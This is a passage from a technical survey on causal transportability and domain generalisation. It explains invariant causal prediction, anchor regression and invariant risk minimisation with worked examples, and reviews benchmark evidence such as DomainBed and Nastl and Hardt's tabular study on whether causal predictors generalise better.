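Every method in this section requires knowing which variables S does not point to. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for a single population. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) states the usual assumption that no unmeasured variable both influences the outcome and differs in distribution between the populations. If the second hospital's severe cases are older than the first's, and age affects recovery but nobody recorded it, the borrowed recovery rate of 50% is wrong for them.

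The most direct check is to collect some outcomes in the new population. If the recovery mechanism is unchanged, 50% of treated severe patients at the second hospital should also recover. With 50 such patients, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so the check would detect only a large change. It also isn't possible until the treatment or the model is in use.

An analyst with data from several populations can look for mechanisms that differ among them. *iSCAN* (2023) does this without first learning the whole graph, assuming each variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus independent noise. A mechanism that was stable in every past population can still change in the next one.

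Hidden variables complicate the comparison. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) shows that a variable's observed distribution given its recorded causes can change even when its mechanism hasn't. A change in a hidden cause changes this distribution only for the variables it directly influences, while a change in how people enter the data also changes it for variables further upstream. The pattern of changes can therefore help tell the two apart.

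Sometimes a trial in one population and an observational study in another measure the effect of the same treatment. If their estimates still disagree after adjustment for the recorded variables, either the effect differs between the populations or the observational study has a hidden confounder. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) notes that the assumptions of a shared effect and no hidden confounding cannot be tested separately, so the disagreement does not show which one is false.

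Evidence from repeated experiments suggests that the usual assumption often fails. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments using the same protocol. They used each site's results to predict another's, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. The prediction intervals contained the other site's result less often than they should have. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Lu and colleagues of welfare-to-work programmes, in which differences in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation between sites.

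But on a standardised scale, the remaining, unexplained shift in outcomes was often smaller than the shift in recorded characteristics. Jin and colleagues used this pattern to widen their intervals, which then contained the other site's result about as often as intended and were much narrower than worst-case bounds. A hospital could use the same approach to estimate how far to trust another hospital's recovery rate, provided the differences between them are many, small and accidental. Jin and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold if one study recruits students and the next recruits middle-aged people, and the same doubt applies if a hospital deliberately changes whom it admits.

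## Learning stable predictors from several environments

The methods in the previous section require a selection diagram. Often nobody knows enough to draw one, but data are available from several environments, meaning populations, places or periods that each have their own distribution. A researcher can then search for features that have the same relation to the outcome in every observed environment, and use them to build an invariant predictor for new environments.

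### Why direct causes are stable

The search relies on the autonomy of mechanisms. An intervention on any variable other than the outcome Y does not change the equation for Y. So if S is the set of all direct causes of Y, and no unmeasured variable influences both Y and the features, P(y | x_S) stays the same under any intervention on the features.

The condition about unmeasured variables matters. If nobody records severity, treatment is the only recorded cause of recovery, yet 57% of treated patients recover where doctors choose the treatment and 67.5% recover where it is assigned by coin toss.

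*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) derives a worst-case guarantee from this stability. For any set of features S whose relation to Y is the same in every environment, f(x) = E[Y | x_S] is a predictor that uses only those features. Across all distributions that share this P(y | x_S), no continuous predictor has a lower worst-case squared error than f. This is because any such distribution can be altered so that the remaining features carry no information about Y. In the altered distribution, f is the best possible predictor, and its error is unchanged because it doesn't use the remaining features.

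If S is the set of direct causes, the guarantee covers arbitrarily large interventions on the features. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) give the linear version in *Anchor regression*, where the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case error over all interventions on the features. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) traces the idea to Haavelmo's 1943 paper.

### What the guarantee costs

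Suppose

Y = X₁ + ε_Y

X₂ = kY + ε₂

where X₁ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. The number k describes how X₂ responds to Y, and it may differ between environments.

The causal predictor uses X₁ alone. It forecasts Y = X₁ and has an average squared error of 1 for every k. Ordinary training on data with k = 1 uses both features and arrives at (X₁ + X₂)/2. In an environment with a different k, the error of that forecast is

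[(1 − k)² + (2 − k)² + 1] / 4

| k in the new environment | Error using both features | Error using X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

Using both features is worse than using the cause alone only if k falls below about 0.38 or rises above about 2.62. Anyone who expects k to stay near 1 is therefore better off using both, but the forecast would fail badly if the effect changed sign. Its error has no upper limit. If someone sets X₂ to 1,000 regardless of Y, the error is about 250,000, while the causal predictor's error is still 1.

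### Invariant causal prediction

In this example we know which feature is the cause. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, proposed a way to find out. Since the direct causes have a stable relation to Y, any set of features without a stable relation can't be the full set of direct causes. The method goes through every possible set:

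1. Fit one linear regression of Y on the set, using the pooled data.
2. Test whether the regression's errors have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the others. Reject the set if they differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Return the features that belong to every set that passed.

This is the faster of two tests in the paper. The other leaves out one environment at a time, fits the regression to the rest, and checks whether the fitted regression predicts the omitted environment as well as it should.

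With a valid test at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature returned is a direct cause. This is because the true set of causes passes the test with at least 95% probability, and if it passes, no feature outside it can belong to every set that passed.

To see the method at work, suppose environment A has k = 1 and environment B has k = 2. Environment C also has k = 2, but X₁ has a variance of 4 there. With unlimited data, regressions in the three environments give

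| Features | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 2 | error 5 |
| X₁ | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 1 | slope 1, error 1 |
| X₂ | slope 0.67, error 0.67 | slope 0.44, error 0.22 | slope 0.48, error 0.24 |
| Both | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | slopes 0.2 and 0.4, error 0.2 | slopes 0.2 and 0.4, error 0.2 |

With data from A and C, the method rejects every set except X₁ and returns X₁. With A and B, the empty set passes too, because the distribution of Y is the same in both. No feature belongs to the empty set, so the method returns nothing. It also returns nothing if there is only one environment. The guarantee still holds in these cases, but it is of little use to someone who needs a forecast.

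Peters and colleagues applied the method to experiments that knock out genes in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity, and the method will return it unless some set without it also passes.

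Users don't have to know which variables the interventions changed, as long as no intervention acted directly on Y. They can also split a single data set into environments using something that Y doesn't affect, such as a variable recorded before Y. Splitting by an effect of Y could destroy the stability they are looking for. The number of feature sets to test doubles with each added feature, so 20 features require about a million tests.

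### Anchor regression

The causal predictor protects against shifts of any size, but most real shifts are limited. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues first described in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021, lets the user choose how much protection to have. It requires an "anchor" A, a variable that causes variation in the training data and that nothing else in the model affects, such as the laboratory or year a record comes from. Only the training data need to include the anchor.

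Any forecast leaves errors. Some part of them is predictable from A by linear regression, and the rest is not. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

(mean square of the rest) + γ × (mean square of the part that A predicts)

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises forecasts whose errors depend on the anchor.

Suppose X₂ is a measurement of Y whose calibration A differs between laboratories:

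Y = X₁ + ε_Y

X₂ = Y + A + ε₂

Again every variance is 1 in the training data. Anchor regression gives X₂ a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and X₁ the remaining weight. Least squares therefore gives X₂ a weight of 1/3, and γ = 4 lowers it to 1/6. As γ grows without limit, only the cause is left. If the laboratories later drift further apart, the errors are

| Variance of A | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 4 | X₁ alone |
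|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 16 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1 |

Among linear forecasts, γ = 4 gives the lowest worst-case error if the variance of A can rise to four times its training value. More generally, *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) states that, for linear models, each γ corresponds exactly to a class of shifts.

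The anchor may influence Y or hidden variables directly, which would disqualify it as an instrumental variable. Anchor regression then no longer recovers the causal coefficients for large γ, but its prediction guarantee still holds. The user still has to guess how large future shifts will be, and the guarantee covers only shifts of the kind the anchor produced in training. It would not cover a change in k in the earlier example, because that change alters a coefficient instead of adding something to X₂.

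*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) extended the method to cases where researchers have only noisy proxies for the anchor. It also lets them tailor the protection to particular shifts, for example when they expect the average of A to move in a known direction.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Neither method suits images, because individual pixels don't cause anything and so there is no sensible list of candidate causes to test. A network trained on photographs of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may learn to classify the background instead of the animal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the stable features at the same time as the predictor.

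The predictor has two stages. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a forecast. With R_e for the average error in environment e, invariant risk minimisation is the problem

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the best use of a "green background" feature differs between the two countries, so the constraint should exclude that feature.

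The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if multiplying all the forecasts by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error. In the linear example, the forecast X₁ has no penalty in any environment. The forecast (X₁ + X₂)/2 has no penalty at k = 1, where it was trained. At k = 2 the penalty is 4, because its forecasts are too extreme, so shrinking them by 29% would reduce the error.

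*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that even this version differs from a working program, which has to estimate each error from a finite sample and search for Φ by gradient descent.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, the earlier task of telling low digits from high ones in coloured images. A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. Colour agrees with the label in most training images but in only 10% of images in the test environment.

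| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Many variants followed, such as V-REx, which penalises differences in the size of the error between environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) lists several methods that keep the original penalty, and notes that they often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training.

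### Too few environments

The linear example shows one way invariant risk minimisation can fail. Suppose k = 1 in environment A and k = 2 in environment B. The forecasts X₁ and (X₂ − X₁)/2 both have zero penalty in each environment. The second has an error of 1.5 in A and 0.5 in B, so its average error is 1, the same as that of X₁. Invariant risk minimisation therefore does not favour X₁, the cause, over (X₂ − X₁)/2. At k = −1, (X₂ − X₁)/2 has an error of 6.5, worse than the 3.5 of the forecast that ordinary training produced at k = 1.

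A third environment with another value of k would expose it. This agrees with a theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues, which requires about d − r + d/r environments for linear models, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent combinations that Φ keeps. Here d = 2 and r = 1, which gives three environments. They called the requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

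Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many environments the method needs in a model of classification. Each label comes with some features whose relation to it never changes and d_e others whose averages vary between environments. In the linear case, the method finds the right predictor when there are more than d_e environments. With d_e or fewer, there is generally a false solution that uses the varying features and has a lower training error than the right one.

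Suppose two background features have the same amount of noise in every environment. For positive cases, they average 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. For negative cases, the signs are reversed. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum averages 4 for positive cases in both environments, so it looks stable and improves the forecasts. In a third environment, where the averages for positive cases are −3 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong label. V-REx would have ruled out the false solution in the regression example, because its errors of 1.5 and 0.5 differ. But it would accept a predictor that uses this sum, which is equally accurate in both training environments. Such combinations are hard to rule out in photographs, which may have thousands of background features, because few data sets have that many environments.

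### Non-linear predictors

A flexible network can fail even when environments outnumber the varying features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. With many varying features, almost all the training data fall in the first region, so the penalty is close to zero and detecting the difference would take an enormous sample.

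If a test environment is even moderately different, almost all of its data falls in the second region. If the relation between the varying features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong about 97.5% of the time or more.

This proves that the objective allows such a predictor, not that training will find it. The 66.9% on Colored MNIST shows that training sometimes finds something better. But the proof removes the theoretical reason to expect the method to succeed in new environments, which was its purpose. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments were varied enough to cover the new ones, ordinary training would do about as well.

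In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a wider group of methods. It would be sufficient for the training data to contain every combination of causal and background factors, such as cows on beaches as well as cows in pastures, but nobody can verify this from a handful of environments. One necessary condition is that the representation keeps all the information about the causal factors, and methods that force features to look alike across environments can discard some of it. Vuong and colleagues recommend protecting the necessary conditions first. They suggest that averaging several models often works better than enforcing invariance because it tends to preserve information.

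### Effects of the outcome

Some effects of the outcome are reliable predictors, although the methods so far have treated such effects as a danger. Suppose the first linear example also includes a feature X₃ = Y + ε₃, where ε₃ again has variance 1 and nothing ever disturbs the mechanism that produces X₃. The forecast (X₁ + X₃)/2 then has an error of 0.5 for every k, half that of the causal predictor.

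The guarantee at the start of this section doesn't help choose between the two, because each is optimal for its own class of distributions. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives conditions under which the best choice is the "stable blanket". This set excludes the direct effects of Y that interventions act on, along with everything downstream of them. Of the remaining features, it is the smallest set that makes the others redundant, here X₁ and X₃. The paper also shows that keeping the stable predictor with the lowest training error, as graph surgery does, isn't safe. In one example, this rule gives a worst-case error of 3/4 when 2/3 was possible.

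*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) showed that using all the stable information does not always minimize worst-case error. It proposes estimating the worst-case error of each stable subset and choosing the subset with the lowest.

For other effects, only the relation from cause to effect is stable. In the earlier label shift example, the disease produces the symptom at the same rate in every clinic, but the chance that someone with the symptom is ill depends on how common the disease is. Invariant risk minimisation requires that chance to be stable, so it would discard the symptom, even though a doctor who knows the local disease rate could use it.

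### Choosing the invariance from the data

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, distinguish three causal structures, each with its own requirement:

- If the outcome causes the features, the features should be independent of the environment given the outcome.
- If the features cause the outcome and a hidden variable influences the features, the outcome should be independent of the environment given the features. Invariant risk minimisation enforces a version of this.
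- If a hidden variable influences both the outcome and some of its effects, the features should be independent of the environment.

The SaCRL method measures how far the current representation violates each requirement, using a statistic that is zero only under independence. It then gives the most weight to the requirement with the smallest violation. The idea is that only the right requirement is compatible with good predictions. The weights start out nearly equal and sharpen during training, so that noisy early measurements don't determine which requirement is favored.

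On Colored MNIST, with the colours reversed in the test environment, the results were

| Method | Requirement | Test accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCE | Features independent of environment given outcome | 10.3% ± 0.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Outcome independent of environment given features | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| V-REx | Similar error in every environment | 24.3% ± 12.8 |
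| Ordinary training | None | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
| SaCRL | Chosen from the data | 45.2% ± 10.0 |

Behnam and Wang classify the task as one where the outcome causes the features, and say that invariant risk minimisation scored low because it enforces the wrong requirement. The table gives this explanation little support, because CIRCE, which enforces the requirement they consider right, came last. The shape of a digit also satisfies all three requirements, since the same mix of digits appears in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that methods using the first requirement should in principle solve the task as well as theirs.

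More likely, every method in the comparison still relied partly on colour, since even 45.2% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The gap between invariant risk minimisation and ordinary training is also small compared with the variation between training runs. Behnam and Wang chose the strength of SaCRL's penalty by its accuracy in the test environment, which a real user could not do.

The evidence that SaCRL can recognise a causal structure is better. In simulations with 5,000 samples, it identified the correct structure at least 95% of the time. On five problems built from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs.

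### Stable responses from changing groups

If a hidden cause influences both the features and the outcome, there may be no stable predictor. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, from May 2026, therefore looks for a different kind of invariance. Its example is a panel whose members answer moral questions, such as whether to test a risky drug on a volunteer. Members choose which questions to answer, and their values influence both that choice and their answers.

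Suppose 90% of people who judge actions by their results would use the drug, but only 20% of people who follow strict rules would. If the first group makes up 80% of those who answer, 76% of the answers are yes. If it makes up 20%, only 34% are yes. The relation between question and answer has changed, although each group responds as before. The paper divides prediction into abduction, which infers who is answering, and deduction, which predicts how such a person would answer. Invariant prediction in effect requires both steps to stay the same, while the new method requires only deduction to stay the same.

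Nobody records people's values, and the 76% could also come from a panel of identical people who each say yes with that probability. Data from the training panels only limit the possible combinations of the two steps. The method searches those combinations by editing the internal representation of a pretrained network. Each edit, called a "transplant", is a linear operation that changes the part used for abduction but not the part used for deduction. Training follows the same loop as the earlier algorithm of Jalaldoust and colleagues. Among the transplants that fit the training data, an adversary looks for the one that makes the current predictor perform worst.

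Under the paper's assumptions, this yields the lowest possible worst-case error. One assumption is that each step computes probabilities from a linear combination of the representation's values. Another is that every transplanted representation corresponds to an input that could occur in the new environment. Nobody can check this in advance, because the method uses no data from that environment.

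On Colored MNIST with reversed colours, the method reached 76.0% accuracy, which is about the highest possible given the mislabelled images. Ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and a dozen other methods scored about 10%. For this comparison, the researchers chose all settings by accuracy in the training environments, where relying on colour improves accuracy.

Accuracy stayed high as long as the adversary's transplants could alter no more than 113 of the representation's 128 dimensions. When they could alter all 128, the error rose to about 90%, because no dimensions were left to encode the stable part.

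Colored MNIST suits the method because colour can change without affecting which digit a shape represents. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method did no better than ordinary training. According to the paper, this is because drawing style can affect which object a picture appears to show, so the deduction step changes too.

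## Tests of causal predictors on new data

Causal and invariant predictors have so far succeeded mostly in simulations and on Colored MNIST, where researchers chose how the data shifted. On naturally occurring shifts, such as when one hospital adopts another's model, ordinary training on every available feature has mostly done better in large comparisons. Researchers disagree about whether those comparisons included the kind of shift that causal predictors are meant to handle.

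### DomainBed

Methods for predicting in new environments used to be hard to compare because each paper had its own datasets, network architectures and way of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed and ran nine methods on seven image collections, each divided into several environments. In PACS, for example, a model might have to classify sketches after training only on the other styles of picture. A later version of the paper covers fourteen methods.

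Every method has settings that someone must choose, such as the strength of the penalty in invariant risk minimisation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete, and they compared three rules. The first picks the settings that do best on held-out data from the training environments. The second leaves out one training environment at a time and picks the settings that do best on the environments left out. The third uses data from the test environment, which wouldn't be available if that environment were truly new.

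When implemented carefully, ordinary training did as well as the best methods on all seven datasets. This suggests that some earlier gains came from weak baselines or generous tuning.

Scores have risen a lot since then, but the reason is unclear. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) points out that recent methods start from networks trained on huge amounts of web data, so the methods themselves may not have improved. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that pretraining can also leak information about the test data. For example, the sketches in PACS are not a new environment for a network already trained on millions of sketches.

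### Sixteen tasks with named features

DomainBed tests whether an algorithm can find stable features in images. It doesn't test what happens when people pick the causes themselves, which is easier with tables of named features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features of each task. In the diabetes task, the model predicts whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, and the environments are racial groups. The 25 features include

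| Group | Rule for inclusion | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects diabetes, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, past smoking | 4 |
| Arguably causal | All of the above, plus features that plausibly affect diabetes, even if diabetes also affects them | Obesity, diet, exercise, current smoking | 17 |
| Anti-causal | Almost certainly an effect of diabetes | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, health insurance | 6 |

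Obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can cause weight gain. Having insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment encourages people to buy insurance.

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for robustness. They tried 50 combinations of settings per method and chose among them using only training-environment data. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

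| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gives the highest accuracy in both old and new environments, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Accuracy falls significantly less with all features than with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy falls less with causal features | 1 of 16 |
| The causal predictor mostly just forecasts the most common outcome | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improves accuracy in the new environment | 5 of 5 |
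| Invariant risk minimisation or a similar method beats standard models that use the arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

The causal predictor held up better only on the hospital mortality task, where it predicted the majority outcome for nearly everyone, and such predictions can be stable even if they aren't useful.

The size of the advantage varies by task. Accuracies in the new environment differ by at most about one percentage point in the diabetes task, but by up to roughly 20 points in the income task.

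Anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, helped prediction when combined with causes. This is surprising because, according to the theory, they are the riskiest features to use. On their own, they did no better than a constant forecast in the training environments, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of features per task. Only one task, ASSISTments, had sets that clearly beat the full set of features. The task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly, and the better sets all lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That feature is almost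 certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception isn't evidence in favor of causal predictors.

Letting an algorithm choose the causes didn't help either. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm, PC, listed the number of weeks a person worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". They doubt that data like theirs meet the conditions of the worst-case guarantee, which requires a complete list of direct causes and an unchanged mechanism for the outcome. The diabetes example supports their doubt, since sex, education, marital status and past smoking are clearly not all the causes of diabetes. They also compare their result to a familiar one in social science, where a causal relationship changed from place to place: smaller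 classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California.

One reason all the features work so well, they suggest, may be that the environments differ only by covariate shift, so the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. A long list of features makes this more plausible because it leaves less for unrecorded differences to explain.

The study is good evidence about causal features as an informed person would choose them. The arguably causal sets were an attempt at a complete list of causes, and their accuracy fell about as much as that of the full set in 15 of the 16 tasks. A predictor with a list that was in fact complete might have done better. Differences between the causal and full sets may also partly reflect their size, since the causal sets were much smaller. For hospital mortality, the causal set had 5 features and the full set had 7,491.

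### Whether the tests contain a harmful shift

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) reply that many of these tests can't show the benefit of ignoring unstable features. A spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass, helps a model predict in training but doesn't hold everywhere. If it still holds in the test environment, a model that relies on it will score higher there than one that ignores it.

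In Colored MNIST, shape gives the right label 75% of the time. Suppose that colour agrees with the label in 90% of training images. One model predicts the label from shape alone, another from colour alone, and a third from colour in half of the images and shape in the rest.

| Share of images where the model follows colour | Training accuracy | Test accuracy if colour agrees 80% of the time | Test accuracy if colour agrees 10% of the time |
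|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Colour is less reliable in both test environments than in training, but in the first it still predicts the label better than shape does. In that environment, the models with higher training accuracy also have higher test accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The models' order reverses only if colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time.

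An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states more generally that a test is valid if the non-causal correlations reverse in the test environment or become much weaker relative to the noise. Training and test accuracy then no longer have a strong positive correlation across models. Salaudeen and colleagues found such a correlation in most of the leading datasets, including many in DomainBed and in WILDS, another widely used collection.

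Colored MNIST is a suitable test because the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test data. Few natural datasets are suitable, and *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for outside events that changed a correlation, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs that learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A fair test would need X-rays of patients who have a collapsed lung but no tube yet. The article also reports harmful correlations in a collection of two million comments on news sites.

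Even where the shift is harmful, special methods may add little. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports these accuracies on its own version of Colored MNIST:

| Training images | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation | Ordinary training on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

Removing the colour by hand helped much more than using an algorithm to detect that colour was unstable, and both advantages shrank as the training data grew. According to the paper, such methods should do best when the unstable signal is simple and shifts strongly, and worse on datasets like those in DomainBed, where the shifts are subtle and involve many dimensions.

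Salaudeen and colleagues are right that a model gains no advantage from withstanding harmful shifts if the test contains none. But their audit covers images and text, so it doesn't show that Nastl and Hardt's 16 tables have the same defect. Keeping only the datasets where accuracy on the line fails also risks circularity, because those are where ignoring unstable features should help. Someone choosing a model needs to know how common harmful shifts are. If most datasets from real hospitals, cameras and websites lack them, that is some evidence that they are uncommon, at least on average.

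The correlation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on new data isn't a perfect indicator either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled data and irrelevant features together can be enough to make it negative.

### Groups for whom better models do worse

An average can hide a harmful shift that affects only some of the cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for such cases. Their method, OODSelect, has three steps:

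1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training environments and record the accuracy of each on held-out data from those environments.
2. Record which test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which higher training-environment accuracy goes with lower test accuracy as strongly as possible.

They used one group of models to find each subset and a different group to measure the correlation. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower were

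| Test set | Examples in the subset | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 55,000 of 71,433 | 77% |
| Comments on news sites (toxic or not) | 25,000 of 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 800 of 2,656 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 1,500 of 6,122 | 25% |
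| PACS (sketches) | 250 of 3,929 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 in the subset. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. In the wildlife photographs, the subset contains animals that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rest are more like the training images, with animals centred and in daylight.

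A correlation can be strongly positive overall and negative for three quarters of the patients. It shows the direction of a change but not its size, so the losses in a large subset can be small. For example, if a better model is 2 points less accurate on 77% of patients and 20 points more accurate on the other 23%, its overall accuracy is about 3 points higher.

A correlation of −0.3 or −0.6 on a subset of new data means that models that are better on average tend to do worse on that subset. It doesn't imply that the best one comes last, so one summary of the study goes too far. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data.

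Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks to rule out the possibility that the negative correlation was a side effect of the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subsets the search found aren't just hard cases. The negative correlation weakened but didn't disappear when the two groups of models had different architectures.

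The search uses the correct labels of the test data, so a hospital can't run it until it has its own outcome data. The study also didn't test whether causal predictors do better on these subsets. Its results undermine the argument that high average accuracy proves an ordinary model safe, but they don't refute Nastl and Hardt's comparison.

### A few labelled cases from the new environment

A hospital that adopts a model can often collect outcomes for some of its own patients. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) work out when causal knowledge helps in this situation. They acknowledge that ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic data, because stable features are hard to find and may predict poorly.

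Their approach is to keep several candidates. Each candidate is a linear predictor trained on plentiful old data with a different set of features, and causal knowledge shortens the list. The new cases then serve to choose among them:

1. Train a predictor on half of the new cases alone, and discard every candidate whose forecasts differ too much from it. If none is left, use this predictor.
2. With the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average. Discard those too far from the average and repeat until nothing changes.

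The first step protects against doing much worse than a model that ignores the old data. Whether the second step finds the best candidate depends on the gap between its error in the new environment and the errors of the others. Kostin and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, a gap of

log(number of candidates) / (number of new cases)

is enough, provided that old data are plentiful and the best candidate is close to the best possible linear predictor. The number of new cases must also exceed a minimum that grows with the number of features.

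With 512 candidates, the logarithm is about 6.2. If we ignore the constant, 50 new cases are enough for a gap of 0.12 in average squared error, and 500 are enough for 0.012. The usual guarantee for picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases requires larger gaps of 0.35 and 0.11, the square roots of these numbers.

They also prove that, with two candidates, no algorithm can reliably get its error within one-eighth of the gap of the better candidate's error if the number of new cases is below a constant divided by the gap. This holds even with unlimited old data. They leave open whether the logarithm is necessary with more than two candidates.

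Their main example is a simplified model of skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms. Each symptom equals the outcome plus noise of variance 1. In the new population, one symptom reads t units higher than before, perhaps because of differences in skin tone, and the other is unchanged. The average squared errors are

| Shift t | All features | Causes and the stable symptom | Causes only |
|---|---|---|---|
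| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.50 | 1 |

The causes alone predict better than the full set only if t exceeds about 2.4, but adding the stable symptom lowers this threshold to about 1.2. Large shifts are also the easiest to detect. At t = 3, the gap between the first two predictors is 0.83, so a handful of new cases can be enough to detect it. Near t = 1.2, detecting the gap would take a great many cases, but the choice hardly matters there because the two predictors are about equally good.

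The example also shows that partial causal knowledge can mislead. Suppose the old data come from two populations that differ only in the first cause. Invariant causal prediction then returns only that cause. If the second cause also rises by t in the new population, a predictor that uses only the first has an error of 2 + t², which is larger than the error from using every variable.

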